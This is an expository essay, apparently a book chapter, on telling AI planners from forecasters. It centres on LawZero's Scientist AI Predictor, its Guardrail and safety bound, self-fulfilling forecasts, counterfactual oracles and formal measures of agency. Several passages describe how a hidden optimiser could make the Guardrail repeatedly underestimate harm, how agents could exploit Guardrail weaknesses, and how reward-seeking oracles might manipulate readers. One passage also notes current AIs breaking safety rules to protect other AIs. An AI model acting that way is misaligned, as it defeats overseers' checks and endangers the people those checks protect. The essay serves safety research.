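Quite different systems could use this rule. One might receive the first and last positions of a finished game and reconstruct how the boxes got there. It too would work from both ends, reject routes through walls and settle on one candidate, since finding the most likely route also involves a maximum. Another might watch someone else play and predict their next moves. The kernels alone don't show whether the target squares mark where the boxes should go, as in the actual player, or where they went, as in the reconstruction.

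Labelling the channels would help show whether the network is forecasting or planning, but it would not be enough, because "a box here will get pushed right" could be part of a forecast or a plan. To tell them apart, the researcher also has to find that the network's own output pushes the box, and that the network finds another route to the same target when one is blocked.

A researcher who had only the kernels would have no grounds for saying that the network has the goal of putting boxes on targets. It would be worse to conclude that the network has no goals because it merely passes local messages, since in this case that conclusion would be false. Even without knowing that the network was moving boxes, the researcher could have predicted that the paths would fade on larger boards, and could have made them reach further by strengthening the kernels.

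## The Scientist AI Predictor

Researchers worked out what the Sokoban network's computation was for only after they had trained it. Developers could instead try to determine this before training, by designing the training to produce a predictor with no preference about what happens. The most developed proposal of this kind is the Scientist AI, from LawZero, a nonprofit that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio founded in Montreal in 2025. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) gives the formal case for it.

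The argument concerns only the Predictor, which assigns probabilities to statements. The scaffold around it selects the queries and which answers to release. If the whole system needs goals, its developers write them openly into the scaffold.

### Queries, facts and claims

The Predictor's variables are sentences that are either true or false, such as "It rains in Montreal on January 1st, 2030". A query consists of a context $x$ and a statement $y$, and the answer $Q(y\mid x)$ is the probability that $y$ is true given that $x$ is true. The Predictor is stateless, so each answer depends only on the current query.

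Most text records what people said, which may be mistaken or self-serving. A network that learns to continue such text learns to imitate the people who wrote it, and Bengio and colleagues worry that it picks up their drives too. They want every item in the training data marked as a fact or someone's claim. Only direct measurements, the results of computations and proven statements count as facts. Everything else is recorded as a claim made by a named source at a certain time. For example, the Flat Earth Society's statement that the Earth is constantly accelerating upward is included as a true record of what the society said.

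The Predictor treats the truth of a claim as a hidden variable. Suppose a new drug has a 10% chance of working, and its maker has a 90% chance of saying it works if it does and a 60% chance of saying so if it doesn't. By Bayes' rule, the maker's statement that the drug works raises the chance to only about 14%. A network that imitated the maker's leaflets would write that the drug works. Wiblin, who interviewed Bengio about the design, describes the question as changing from "What would a human say next?" to "What is probably true?"

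A second trained component, the Explainer, proposes hidden statements that could account for a record, always including one about whether the claim is true. The Predictor assigns probabilities to these statements. Averaging over several sets of statements can give a better answer than one pass through the network, much as a proof sketch can make someone more confident in a conjecture.

### The posterior as the target

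Let $P_0$ be a prior over causal models of the world, and let $D_n$ be the $n$ records in the training data. The Predictor's target is the posterior

$$P_n(y\mid x)=P_0(y\mid x,D_n)$$

Training minimises a loss that is zero only when $Q$ matches $P_n$ on every query. The target $P_n$ has the same form as the posterior for a language model tuned on reward, but here the factors that multiply the prior measure how well each causal model explains the records.

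Released answers need separate treatment, because releasing one is an event in the world. Bengio and colleagues write $\widetilde Q(y\mid x)$ for the answer that the scaffold releases, which can also be a refusal to predict, and they treat the release as an intervention. The query

$$Q\big(z\mid x,\,do(\widetilde Q(y\mid x)=q)\big)$$

gives the probability of $z$ if the scaffold releases the figure $q$. As with pushing the barometer needle, the intervention can change the Predictor's probabilities for later events but leaves those for past events alone. The model that copied expert traders lacked this separation.

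### Training that ignores consequences

Under consequence-invariant training, developers may not reward, penalise, rank or select a Predictor because of what releasing its answers does, would do or should do. The Predictor can still learn to forecast the consequences of its answers. But developers cannot, for example, save several versions during training and keep whichever version's forecasts prove most accurate after release. If they observe the effects of a released answer, they can add those observations to the dataset for the next training run as ordinary records.

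Bengio and colleagues also define consequence invariance formally. A Predictor is consequence-invariant if its answer to a query stays the same under any reshuffling of possible futures, applied to the query, that leaves the past and all the prior probabilities unchanged. One such reshuffling exchanges heads and tails for every future coin toss. They prove that the posterior $P_n$ has this property. The training records lie in the past and the reshuffling doesn't change the prior, so Bayes' rule gives the same result for the original query and the reshuffled one.

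A toy example in the paper shows what the property excludes. A number moves up or down by one at each step. If a Predictor publishes a chance of moving up that is between 25% and 75%, that becomes the true chance, so every forecast in that range is correct. A Predictor could publish 75% whenever the number is below 10 and 25% whenever it is above 10. Its forecasts would always be correct, and they would keep the number near 10.

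Swapping up and down is an allowed reshuffling here, so a consequence-invariant Predictor that gives 75% at 5 must give 25% at −5. The Predictor that steers towards 10 gives 75% at both, so it fails the test. One that steers towards 0 passes, because the swap leaves its target unchanged. Bengio and colleagues point out this gap and add that the protection is limited by how many such symmetries statements in the query language can express.

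The definition also depends on the prior. A prior could favour futures in which a certain company prospers, just as an active inference agent's goal prior favours finding the reward. The allowed reshufflings would then have to preserve that bias, so the posterior could share it and still count as consequence-invariant. The paper therefore has to assume separately that nobody has chosen the prior or the data to promote an outcome.

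An imperfect Predictor will make lopsided errors and so will not meet the definition. The formal requirement therefore applies to the training process, which must treat a Predictor and its reshuffled counterpart alike. Bengio and colleagues argue, without a full proof, that any objective that rewards preferred outcomes would violate this requirement. They concede that outsiders would find it hard to test whether a training process meets it.

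### The safety bound

No real training run reaches $P_n$ exactly, and an imperfect Predictor might be dangerous. The design includes a Guardrail, which uses the Predictor's forecasts to check each answer before release. The Guardrail compares the log odds of a designated harm $H$ if the scaffold releases the answer with the log odds if the scaffold withholds it, and blocks the release if the increase reaches a threshold. For example, raising the chance of harm from 0.1% to 0.2% increases the log odds by 0.69.

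A dangerous Predictor is one that, even behind this Guardrail, would raise the log odds of $H$ by more than a fixed limit over its whole deployment. To bound the chance of getting one, Bengio and colleagues sort Predictors into bands with roughly equal training loss. $R_{\text{shell}}$ is the largest fraction of dangerous Predictors in any band before training, when the weights are random. $C_{\text{bad}}$ is the most that training can multiply that fraction within a band. Then at every step of training,

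$$\Pr(\text{the Predictor is dangerous})\;\le\;C_{\text{bad}}\,R_{\text{shell}}$$

If at most one Predictor in a billion is dangerous at any level of loss, and training makes dangerous ones at most a thousand times more common at each level, the chance that training produces a dangerous one is at most one in a million. This is because the chance at each level is at most a thousand times one in a billion, and the overall chance is an average of these chances, weighted by how likely training is to end at each level.

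The hard part is showing that the product is small. For $R_{\text{shell}}$, Bengio and colleagues consider only harms that need many coordinated errors. In their example, a Guardrail for a mental-health chatbot would have to misjudge 100 critical messages for each of 100 users before the harm occurred. If 1% of Predictors made any given error, and the errors were independent, the fraction making all 10,000 would be $10^{-20000}$.

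They call this number illustrative, and the theorem doesn't assume independence. But the estimate can change enormously if the errors aren't independent. If a single misunderstanding of "severe harm" caused all 10,000 errors, the dangerous pattern would be as common as the misunderstanding, which could be one Predictor in a hundred. They answer that such a misreading would clash with paraphrases, implications and contradictions elsewhere in the data, and so raise the loss.

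*Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK* (Bengio, 2025) gives a similar estimate for the board game Go. If one move in a hundred is good and a game takes a hundred moves, random play finds a winning line with probability $10^{-200}$. But programs trained on wins and losses learn to play Go very well. Training that selects for a behavior can produce it even if it is very rare among random networks, so the bound depends heavily on $C_{\text{bad}}$.

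Consequence-invariant training is supposed to keep $C_{\text{bad}}$ small by removing the signal for such a search. Without that signal, the dangerous fraction could increase only through accidental correlations between dangerousness and something the training process responds to, such as the size of a network's gradients. Bengio and colleagues suggest checking whether such features predict proxies for dangerous behaviour among networks with the same loss; a strong correlation would count against the argument.

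The theorem also measures danger by the posterior, not by what would actually happen. If the data contain no sign of a hazard, $P_n$ won't reflect it, and the Predictor can cause harm without counting as dangerous. The exact posterior must also be safe behind the Guardrail. This isn't guaranteed, because small risks from many releases can add up to a large one.

### What is proved and what exists

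The paper keeps the labels "theorem" and "proposition" for formal results and uses "claim", "argument" and "assumption" for the rest.

| Status | Part of the case |
|---|---|
| Proved | The posterior is consequence-invariant |
| Proved, given a limit on $C_{\text{bad}}$ | The safety bound |
| Argued | $C_{\text{bad}}$ and $R_{\text{shell}}$ are small |
| Argued | The Predictor will understand statements as people intend them |
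| Assumed | Training converges to the posterior on the queries that matter |
| Assumed | The exact posterior is safe behind the Guardrail |
| Left for later | A working method for marking facts and claims |

Nobody has measured the two factors in the bound, and the paper says that neither can be computed directly in practice. Finding many dangerous Predictors in one band would refute the claim that $R_{\text{shell}}$ is small, but finding none would not prove it. Readers who doubt the limit on $C_{\text{bad}}$ can rely on the simpler result that, with enough computing power, the Predictor approaches the posterior and becomes as safe as the posterior is, though this does not guarantee safety during training.

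The system is at an early stage. In late November 2026, LawZero's research page listed overview papers and a study of whether language models can detect changes to their own activations, but no trained Predictor. According to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027. LawZero (2026) announced up to C$300 million from Canada and Germany for the work.

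### From forecasts to plans

Suppose a city wants to keep winter flu admissions below a target and has three options. A scaffold can ask the Predictor for the chance of meeting the target under each one, with the action written as an intervention:

$$Q(\text{target met}\mid x,\,do(\text{action}))$$

The table gives illustrative answers. It also shows how often cities have chosen each option, assuming their choices didn't depend on how bad the winter was.

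| Action | Past cities that chose it | Chance of meeting the target under $do(\text{action})$ | Chance that a city did this, given that it met the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50% | 30% | 38% |
| Advertise vaccination | 40% | 45% | 46% |
| Open mobile clinics | 10% | 60% | 15% |

One more line of code finds the highest number in the third column and sends an order to open the clinics. The system is now planning, as ARollout did, although every number it used was an honest forecast. The Predictor would do the same computation for an epidemiologist writing a report on the three policies.

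The last column answers a different query, about which action a city took given that it met the target. A historian might ask this, but the answer is a poor guide to what to do. Advertising ranks first because many cities tried it, and clinics rank last because few did. If cities had mostly opened clinics in their worst winters, the column's figure for clinics would be even lower, while the interventional query would correct for the harsh winters.

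The historian's query is not inherently safe, though. A scaffold could use the last column as the new starting frequencies and repeat the query, as in the card game, until it chose the best option almost every time.

Statelessness doesn't prevent planning over many steps either, because the scaffold can store the history. After each action, it adds what happened to the context $x$ and queries the predictor again. The scaffold can also look ahead, though slowly. With ten possible actions and ten possible observations at each step, evaluating every way that three actions could play out takes 100,000 queries about the goal, plus others about how likely each observation is.

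Bengio and colleagues accept all this. They note that a system can be agentic even if its Predictor isn't, and they exclude the safety of agentic scaffolds from their guarantee, along with deliberate misuse. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) repeats the exclusion and adds that the organisation is now researching agentic extensions. The guarantee concerns goals that might arise inside the Predictor, so it doesn't cover the flu planner's goal, which is in the scaffold.

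Moving the goal there helps because anyone can read the line of code that picks the clinics. It helps less if the scaffold also contains a second network that proposes the actions. *AI Safety* (2026) gives the example of an agentic scaffold that proposes installing a software patch, which the Predictor then assesses. The Guardrail could block a patch that looked harmful. But if a dozen patches would pass the check, the proposing network would still select which of them to put forward, and the basis for its selection would be as hard to read as in any other network. Bengio acknowledges that developers will also have to design the agents so that they don't exploit weaknesses in the Guardrail.

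The Guardrail is a very small planner. It forecasts the harm from releasing an answer and the harm from withholding it, then chooses whether to release it. Bengio and colleagues describe it as intentionally sensitive to consequences, and say this is acceptable because the goal is explicit and external to the Predictor.

### Forecasts that change what they forecast

A forecast can also affect the world without any planner, because people read it. Suppose the chance of a run on a bank is 5% if the published forecast is below 30%, and 90% otherwise, because a high figure frightens depositors. Publishing 20% would be wrong, since the chance would then be 5%. Publishing 5% or 90% would be correct.

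Bengio and colleagues express this as a consistency condition on the released figure $q$:

$$q=Q\big(y\mid x,\,do(\widetilde Q(y\mid x)=q)\big)$$

The Predictor must still give the same forecast after taking into account the effect of publishing it. Both 5% and 90% meet this condition, because the Predictor gives a 5% chance of a run if the scaffold publishes 5% and a 90% chance if it publishes 90%. The scaffold has to choose between them, and the rule it uses to choose also determines how likely a run is.

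A scaffold that prefers the more accurate forecast can end up choosing the one that causes a run. The expected squared error is 0.0475 for the forecast of 5% and 0.09 for the forecast of 90%, so here the scaffold would publish 5%. But if the run had a 20% chance after a low forecast and a 99% chance after a high one, the errors would be 0.16 and 0.0099, and the same rule would set off the run because nearly certain disasters are easy to predict. *Underspecification of Oracle AI* describes this incentive in systems that developers score on accuracy, using the example of a trusted forecaster of share prices. Consequence-invariant training rules out choosing between versions by their accuracy after release for the same reason.

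The paper instead requires the scaffold to choose by explicit, audited criteria. These can include the predicted probability of the harm $H$, so if the designers listed a bank run as a harm, the scaffold publishes the 5% forecast. This works when one outcome is plainly worse. If two self-consistent election forecasts favoured different candidates, an audit would show which rule the scaffold used, but no rule would be neutral.

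Sometimes no forecast is consistent. Suppose a forecast of 30% or more prompts the central bank to step in, which cuts the chance of a run to 10%, while a lower forecast leaves the chance at 60%. Every forecast is then wrong. Bengio and colleagues allow the scaffold to publish the forecast that comes closest to satisfying the condition. Here that is 30%, which is 20 points too high but brings in the central bank.

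Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) proposed an earlier solution, the counterfactual oracle, in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*. An oracle is an AI that can only answer questions. As a worst case, they assume that it maximises reward and would manipulate its readers into releasing it if that increased its reward. Occasionally, at random, the system hides the oracle's answer from everyone, which they call an erasure, and an automatic process later scores the answer against what happened. When people can read the answer, the oracle receives no reward. Its best strategy is therefore to forecast what would happen if nobody saw the forecast, and it gains nothing by manipulating readers.

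They tested the idea with a small network that predicted the profits of 26 imaginary companies. Publishing a prediction changed a company's profit to 70% of what it would otherwise have been plus 60% of the prediction. A company heading for a profit of 6 would make 7.8 if a prediction of 6 were published. The consistent prediction for that company was 10.5, because publishing it would produce a profit of 10.5. The network's error fell to zero when its predictions were hidden, but not when they were published.

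A scaffold could get the counterfactual oracle's answer from the Predictor by asking for the chance of a bank run under $do(\text{no prediction})$. If that chance is 5%, publishing it does no damage. If it is 40%, publishing it frightens depositors and raises the chance to 90%. The counterfactual oracle's honest answer can therefore start a bank run even though the oracle has no incentive to start one.

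The oracle's design also fails if people respond to an erasure by asking a second oracle the same question. The first oracle would then forecast a world in which people read the second one's answer. Armstrong (2019), in *Oracles, sequence predictors, and self-confirming predictions*, later showed that the method doesn't need a reward, because a plain sequence predictor can forecast the next observation on the assumption that an erasure will occur. That version is closer to the Scientist AI, whose developers try to prevent preferences from forming instead of giving a reward-seeking system a harmless way to earn its reward.

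### Hidden optimisers and unspoken knowledge

Even if training never rewards consequences, it might produce a network that contains an optimiser with aims of its own. *Some reasons why a predictor wants to be a consequentialist* gives an argument for expecting this. The model that best predicts the data may be one that pursues ends, because such systems are more general than collections of rules of thumb. A common reply is that developers fit predictors to past observations, which the predictor cannot change. That removes the reward for influencing the world, but a network could still acquire an aim that training never rewarded.

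Bengio and colleagues reply that the source of the danger doesn't matter. To bring about a difficult harm, a hidden optimiser would have to make the Guardrail underestimate the risk repeatedly. Those underestimates depart from the posterior, so they raise the loss, and Bengio and colleagues require training to give safety queries substantial weight. A Predictor with a hidden optimiser counts as dangerous in the bound if it would behave this way, and they argue that such Predictors are rare.

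This reply is sound as a claim about the theorem, which covers dangerous Predictors of every kind, but it is a less convincing reason to think that the numbers in the bound are small. A hidden optimiser is a single mechanism that could coordinate thousands of errors, so multiplying the chances of separate errors is a poor way to estimate how rare such an optimiser is. If such mechanisms also help with prediction, training might favour them for that reason alone, which would raise $C_{\text{bad}}$ even if training never rewarded consequences.

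A second objection is the problem of eliciting latent knowledge. A network might internally represent that a software patch opens a back door and still put the chance of harm at 1%. Training on recorded facts checks only answers about those facts, and perhaps nobody has recorded facts of this sort.

Part of the reply is that the Predictor's hidden variables are sentences in ordinary language. Anyone can use the form reserved for facts to ask whether the patch opens a back door, and the Explainer has to write out the statements behind an answer. The Predictor assigns probabilities to those statements, and the loss penalises inconsistent probabilities. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that this solves only part of the problem, because a network may contain knowledge that it never expresses in words.

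Bengio argues that a partial solution is enough for safety. With enough data and computing power, the Predictor will be right whenever it is highly confident, though it may output "unknown" for a question it could have answered. A probability of harm is neither true nor false, so this guarantee doesn't seem to cover it. Bengio's solution is to ask whether the posterior probability of harm lies between, say, 90% and 95%, which is a definite mathematical question. A Guardrail that blocks an action whenever it gets an uncertain answer would then lose some usefulness but not much safety.

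However, the promise holds only in the limit of infinite training. The paper notes that after any finite amount of training, there may be rare queries on which the Predictor is confident and wrong. These errors matter little if queries arrive at random, but an agent searching for actions the Guardrail would approve might find the errors. The guarantee doesn't cover such adversarial queries.

Bengio said the hardest part of the programme might be that the meaning of the hidden statements could drift. The Predictor could come to use "this will cause harm" to mean something slightly different from what people mean by it. He suggested testing for this by comparing the Predictor's usage with an ordinary language model's. Reverse-engineering the inference algorithm would not reveal the drift, because the algorithm would stay the same.

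## Conditions on queries, variables and outputs

Bengio and colleagues try to keep goals out of the Predictor by restricting how developers train it and what they do with its answers, rather than by choosing a particular inference algorithm. The other cases also differ mainly in these two respects. In the table, "factors" includes a trained network's weights.

| Case | Clamped or favoured | What the output sets | Where the output goes | Where the factors came from |
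|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer hearing the alarm | The alarm, as heard | Nothing | The engineer | Known odds |
| Lever planner | Success, as wanted | The lever | The machine | Known odds, chosen rewards |
| Kalman filter | The receiver's readings | Nothing | A display or a regulator | Measured noise |
| Linear-quadratic regulator | Zero distance from the course | The thruster | The boat | Measured dynamics, chosen costs |
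| Value belief propagation | High reward | Each action | The game | Known odds, chosen rewards |
| Active inference agent | Past and preferred observations | The next move | The maze | Known or learned model, chosen preferences |
| Decision Transformer | Past moves, a requested return | The next action | The game | Prediction of recordings |
| Reward-tuned language model | The prompt; high-scoring text | Each word of the answer | A reader or a program | Prediction of text, then reward |
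| Sokoban network | The current board | The next move | The game | Reward |
| Small token predictors | The tokens so far | Nothing | Researchers | Prediction |
| Scientist AI Predictor | Records, the asker's suppositions | Nothing directly | The scaffold | Fixed records |

No single column separates the forecasters from the planners. The Sokoban network receives only the current board, but a forecaster could receive the same input, and the Decision Transformer learned only to predict. In hand-built planners, the last column is usually simple. For example, *A Unified View of Algorithms for Path Planning Using Probabilistic Inference* (2021) assumes that the agent already knows how its actions change its position, so every table either describes the world or encodes the goal. Training can mix tables that describe the world with tables that encode the goal.

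Taken together, the columns suggest five conditions for a non-agentic system:

- **Queries:** every clamped value is a record or the asker's supposition, and never an outcome the system wants.
- **Variables:** the system does not infer its own outputs from their wanted effects.
- **Outputs:** the system reports its answers. Nothing selects them for their effects or feeds them back as new queries.
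- **Origin:** no reward for outcomes shaped any factor.
- **Coverage:** the recognised algorithm accounts for everything that affects the output, including the choice of query.

### Records, suppositions and wishes

The Decision Transformer shows why queries matter. It had learned only to predict agents moving at random, but it nearly always completed the key-and-door task when an operator set the return to the value for success.

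As worded, the condition on queries is circular, because checking it requires knowing what the system wants. It is more practical to check what each clamped value depends on. Records change with the sensor readings and suppositions change with the question, but a wish stays the same when either changes. A researcher can feed the system false readings and unrelated questions to see which internal values stay fixed. If the receiver shows the boat 2 metres off course, the filter's clamped reading becomes 2 while the regulator's target stays at zero. Physical constants stay fixed too, so the researcher also has to check whether the output moves the world towards the fixed value.

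A supposition can also express what a person wants a machine to do. *Spatial Concept-Based Navigation with Human Speech Instructions via Probabilistic Inference* (2020) applies control as inference to robots that follow spoken instructions. If someone tells such a robot to go to the kitchen, the goal comes from the speaker and changes with the instruction, but the robot still plans a route and drives there.

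### Outputs inferred from their effects

A historian who asks what a city probably did, given that it met its flu target, is clamping the outcome to a supposed value. If city officials ask the same question about the coming winter and act on the answer, they are planning, even though the query and the posterior are the same.

To test for this, a researcher can overwrite the output with random values and record which variables in the world change. Overwriting the answer changes a page in a book in the historian's case and whether the clinics open in the city's. The researcher then finds those variables in the model and checks whether messages from later outcomes reach them. This requires knowing what the internal variables stand for, which Taufeeque and colleagues had to work out channel by channel for the Sokoban network.

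### Answers selected for their effects

A planner can meet both conditions by working forwards. The flu scaffold, for example, clamps only suppositions and never infers an action from its effects, but it still picks the option with the best forecast.

A researcher could detect this kind of selection by comparing the answers a system computes with the answers it releases. In the two-answer example of reward tuning, the filtering scaffold would release the second answer far more often than the base model gave it. To find loops, a researcher can replace an answer with a random one and see whether the next query changes.

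A causal diagram can also help rule out some instrumental goals. According to *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019), an agent has an instrumental goal to cause an event if it can cause the event and the event would increase the reward it observes. If the diagram has no path from the system's answers to any score it receives, the system has no instrumental goal of this kind. The paper notes that such diagrams can show only that these goals are absent, not that they are present.

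The condition on outputs is too strict. The Scientist AI violates it twice, because the Guardrail withholds answers because of the effects they would have, and the Explainer's statements return to the Predictor as queries. A loop that only refines an answer gives the system no information about the effects of its answers. The condition should therefore prohibit only loops that feed an answer's effects on the world back into the system, and selecting answers for their expected effects on the world. The Guardrail would still violate this narrower condition, which is reasonable, since it is a small planner with a published goal.

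### Where the factors came from

Someone examining the language model that writes misleading product reviews would see a prompt go in and likely words come out. Nobody clamps "sale" when the model runs, because tuning built the preference for sales into the weights.

Training records are the best evidence about origin. Developers can also train two copies on the same data, each with its own version of a simulated town. Residents follow the forecasts in one version and do the opposite in the other. If the forecasts' effects play no part in training, the copies should differ only as much as models from two ordinary training runs do.

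Rewards for predicted outcomes count as well. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) examines a proposal to stop content recommenders from pushing users towards extreme views. The recommender would be rewarded for clicks predicted by a model of the user, instead of for real clicks. But if developers had fitted that model to past clicks, it would reflect how recommendations change people's opinions, and the recommender could still learn to exploit those changes.

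The absence of reward in a network's own training doesn't rule out misleading outputs either. If developers train a second network only to predict what the review-writing model would say, it will learn to write the same misleading reviews. The condition on origin therefore has to cover the systems that produced the training data. This is one reason Bengio and colleagues want claims in the data to be marked as claims.

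### What the algorithm leaves out

An autopilot's Kalman filter meets the other four conditions because it clamps readings, infers only the boat's position, outputs its estimate and uses measured noise levels. The autopilot still steers the boat towards its course, because its regulator uses the estimate. Researchers who correctly identified the filter would be wrong to conclude that the autopilot has no goal.

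A good test is to replace the part researchers think they understand with a textbook implementation, remove everything else and see whether the whole system behaves as before. The comparison has to include the queries the system makes, because in ARollout, for instance, the program that runs the forecasts does the planning. A description that fits any weights, such as Coppola's, fails this test unless it also specifies the variables and factors.

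Substitution can miss rare behaviour. If researchers found no difference on 3,000 random queries, they could say with 95% confidence that fewer than one random query in a thousand would produce one. This is less reassuring if the queries come from another program that is searching for the exceptions.

### Whether the five conditions are enough

Suppose a system forecasts chess games by ordinary message passing. To predict a grandmaster's next move, it needs a table of likely moves, and the best way to compute that table may be to search for strong moves. In that case, one of the system's factors is a chess engine. This doesn't give the system a goal of winning, because the grandmaster chooses the moves and the search affects only their predicted probabilities.

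Still, the researcher has to examine the factors as well as the algorithm that combines them, because the kind of hidden optimiser that concerns Bengio and colleagues could also be inside a factor.

Models that simulate agents are a harder problem. A language model trained only on recorded text can predict the next message from a fraudster to a customer, and to do this well it must represent what the fraudster is trying to achieve. If a program samples a message from that forecast and sends it, the customer receives a real attempt at fraud. Although the clamped values were records and training involved no reward, the system inferred the words from effects that the fraudster wanted. The condition on variables must therefore cover effects that anyone wants, if the output helps to bring them about.

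*AI Safety* suggests that imitating human drives could explain some misbehaviour in current systems, such as breaking safety rules to protect other AIs. Bengio and colleagues distinguish between predicting an agent and being one, which is a clear distinction when the output is a probability but much less clear when a program acts on a sample.

Someone can also add an outer loop after the tests are complete. Kenton and colleagues describe a similar division in a common reinforcement learning design, where a critic predicts the reward for each action and an actor only picks the action with the best prediction. Because the critic's only goal is accuracy, a diagram that treats it as the sole agent suggests that the system isn't trying to influence its surroundings, even though the two components together are.

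The five conditions are therefore enough only for a particular system as deployed, and only if researchers also apply them to any planners inside its factors. Researchers would have to test again after any change to the scaffold. Bengio and colleagues leave open whether their safety properties would hold for several interacting Predictors, and showing that each Predictor meets the five conditions on its own wouldn't settle that question.

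### Changing the effects of an action

Formal accounts of agency are another way to check these judgements. The flu example is useful for comparing these accounts because the epidemiologist and the scaffold can both use the same forecasts (30% for doing nothing, 45% for advertising and 60% for clinics).

Kenton and colleagues define agents as systems that would adapt their behaviour if their actions influenced the world differently. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe is not an agent, because it wouldn't change if the pipe were wider. If staff shortages reduced the clinics' chance of success to 20%, and the Predictor had records of this, the scaffold would order advertising instead, which makes it look like an agent. But the epidemiologist's report would also change, because it forecasts the effect of clinics.

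Their full definition has a further step, which is probably the clearest test of whether an output is a plan or a forecast. Researchers cut the output off from its effects, then vary the clinics' success again. Suppose city hall ignores all orders, and the scaffold queries the effect of sending each one. Every order then has the same forecast, so the scaffold sends its default order however well clinics work. The report's figure would still change from 60% to 20%, even if nobody was going to read the report.

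Kenton and colleagues count a system as an agent only if it can learn about a change in the effects of its actions. If someone rewired a heater so that it cooled the room, its thermostat would carry on as before, so they don't count the thermostat alone as an agent, although they do count the thermostat together with the process that created it. They treat most networks with frozen weights the same way. The Sokoban network can find another route when one is blocked, but it probably couldn't cope if pushing a box right moved it left. On this account, it would be an agent only together with its training, which seems too strict for a system that pursues the same targets by different routes.

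### Predicting behaviour from a goal

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, object that the test from Kenton and colleagues depends on how researchers label the variables. The same model of a mouse looking for cheese contains an agent if some variables carry the label "mechanism", and no agent if none do. Their alternative is a score for how much a goal helps to predict behaviour, compared with assuming random choice. For one decision among $N$ options, it is

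$$\mathrm{MEG}=\max_\beta\;\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}\Big[\ln\pi_\beta(a)-\ln\frac1N\Big],\qquad \pi_\beta(a)\propto e^{\beta\,\mathbb{E}[U\mid a]}$$

Here $\pi$ is the system's actual behaviour, $U$ is the supposed goal, and $\pi_\beta$ is the policy with exponentiated rewards, where $\beta$ measures how strongly the system pursues the goal. A mouse with two options that goes towards the cheese 80% of the time scores 0.19 out of a maximum of 0.69 (ln 2).

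The flu example has three options, so the maximum is 1.10. If $U$ is 1 for meeting the target and 0 for missing it, the formula gives these scores.

| What the city does | Score for the flu target |
|---|---|
| Always opens clinics | 1.10 |
| Opens clinics 80% of the time, and takes each other option 10% | 0.41 |
| Chooses at random | 0 |
| Always advertises | 0 |
| Follows past cities (50% nothing, 40% advertising, 10% clinics) | 0.12 |
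| Always does nothing | 1.10 |

Always doing nothing scores as high as always opening clinics because the measure treats avoiding an outcome and seeking it as equally goal-directed. Past cities score 0.12 because their choices tended away from the target, although they were more likely trying to save money. Always advertising scores zero because it is the middle option, which no goal involving only the target can explain.

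MacDermott and colleagues accept that the score depends heavily on which variables researchers measure. A low score may mean only that they measured the wrong ones. Any system that behaves predictably can get the maximum score when the measured variables are its own actions, so scoring a language model on the text it writes would not be very informative.

They also prove that a system scores zero for anything it can't affect, so a report that nobody acts on scores zero. But if the report names the most promising option and the city always follows it, the report scores 1.10, the same as the scaffold's order, even if it is just an honest forecast.

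Changing how the city responds to the report would distinguish honest reporting from the goal of getting the city to meet its target. Suppose the city did nothing whenever the report named clinics, and opened clinics whenever it named doing nothing. An honest report would still name clinics, but a system with that goal would learn to name doing nothing. MacDermott and colleagues suggest measuring behaviour under interventions like this, but leave it for future work.

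The score is best understood as evidence that success was not accidental. In one experiment, an agent on a grid had to reach a goal region while avoiding a cliff. The best policy scored 37.8 when the region was one square and 16.8 when it was three, because reaching an easier goal is weaker evidence of aiming for it. Bengio and colleagues similarly describe the signature of intention as reliably producing an outcome that unaimed behaviour would almost never reach.

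### Where the agent begins and ends

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* that agency can be measured only relative to a reference frame, which is a set of decisions made by the observer. In the definition they start from, an agent has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal and adapts its behaviour to pursue it. The observer has to decide what counts as each of these.

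In the flu example, a boundary around the Predictor contains only forecasts, but adding the scaffold makes the system a planner. If the boundary also includes the officials who wrote the scaffold, they look like the source of the action, with the software as their tool. The goal could be to meet the target, or just to pick the largest of three numbers. The scaffold adapts if a different order counts as adaptation, but not if adaptation requires a change in its rule.

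Abel and colleagues are right that these choices affect the answer, and Kenton and colleagues also say that their results depend on the chosen variables. But Abel and colleagues' argument, which they present as philosophical rather than formal, doesn't establish that the choices are arbitrary, as they claim. Once we draw the boundary around the Predictor and the scaffold, it is a matter of fact whether the order would change if clinics stopped working. Anyone worried about what the city will do also has a good reason to include everything that determines the order. Abel and colleagues themselves mention predictive power as a possible way to choose between frames.

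### Planning algorithms that build hypotheses

If how an algorithm is used matters more than its type, some systems that run planning algorithms should have no goals in the world. Generative flow networks (GFlowNets), for example, are trained to build objects piece by piece, producing each possible object with a probability proportional to its score. If the objects are hypotheses and the score is the prior times the likelihood, the network samples from the posterior.

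Suppose a lawn is wet, and the posterior gives 40% to rain alone, 40% to a leaking pipe alone and 20% to both. The network starts with an empty hypothesis and adds causes until it stops. Maximum entropy reinforcement learning, with the log of the posterior probability as the final reward, would make the network output "both" a third of the time instead of a fifth, because the two causes can be added in either order and each order gets the full weight of 0.2.

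Tiapkin, Naumov and colleagues (2023), in *Generative Flow Networks as Entropy-Regularized RL*, proved that an extra reward at each step corrects this. They fix a rule for taking objects apart, called the backward policy, and reward each step with the log of the probability that this rule would undo it. If the rule removes either cause from "both" with equal probability, the reward for adding the second cause is log 0.5, or about −0.69, which halves the weight of each order of adding the causes. The best policy for these rewards, with an entropy bonus whose weight is exactly 1, then samples from the posterior.

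The policy comes from the same soft Bellman recursion as the lever machine's policy. At the partial hypothesis "rain", stopping has a weight of 0.4 and adding the leak has a weight of 0.1, so the value of "rain" is ln 0.5 and the policy stops there 80% of the time.

Tiapkin and colleagues also show that a policy's shortfall in value equals the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the way it builds objects and the ideal way. Maximising this reward is therefore the same as making the samples more accurate.

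Deleu, Nouri and colleagues (2024) extended the correction to rewards that arrive along the way in *Discrete Probabilistic Inference as Control in Multi-path Environments*. They proved that several training objectives for GFlowNets are the same as objectives from maximum entropy reinforcement learning, apart from a constant factor. *Random Policy Evaluation Uncovers Policies of Generative Flow Networks* (2024) links GFlowNets to standard reinforcement learning through evaluating a random policy.

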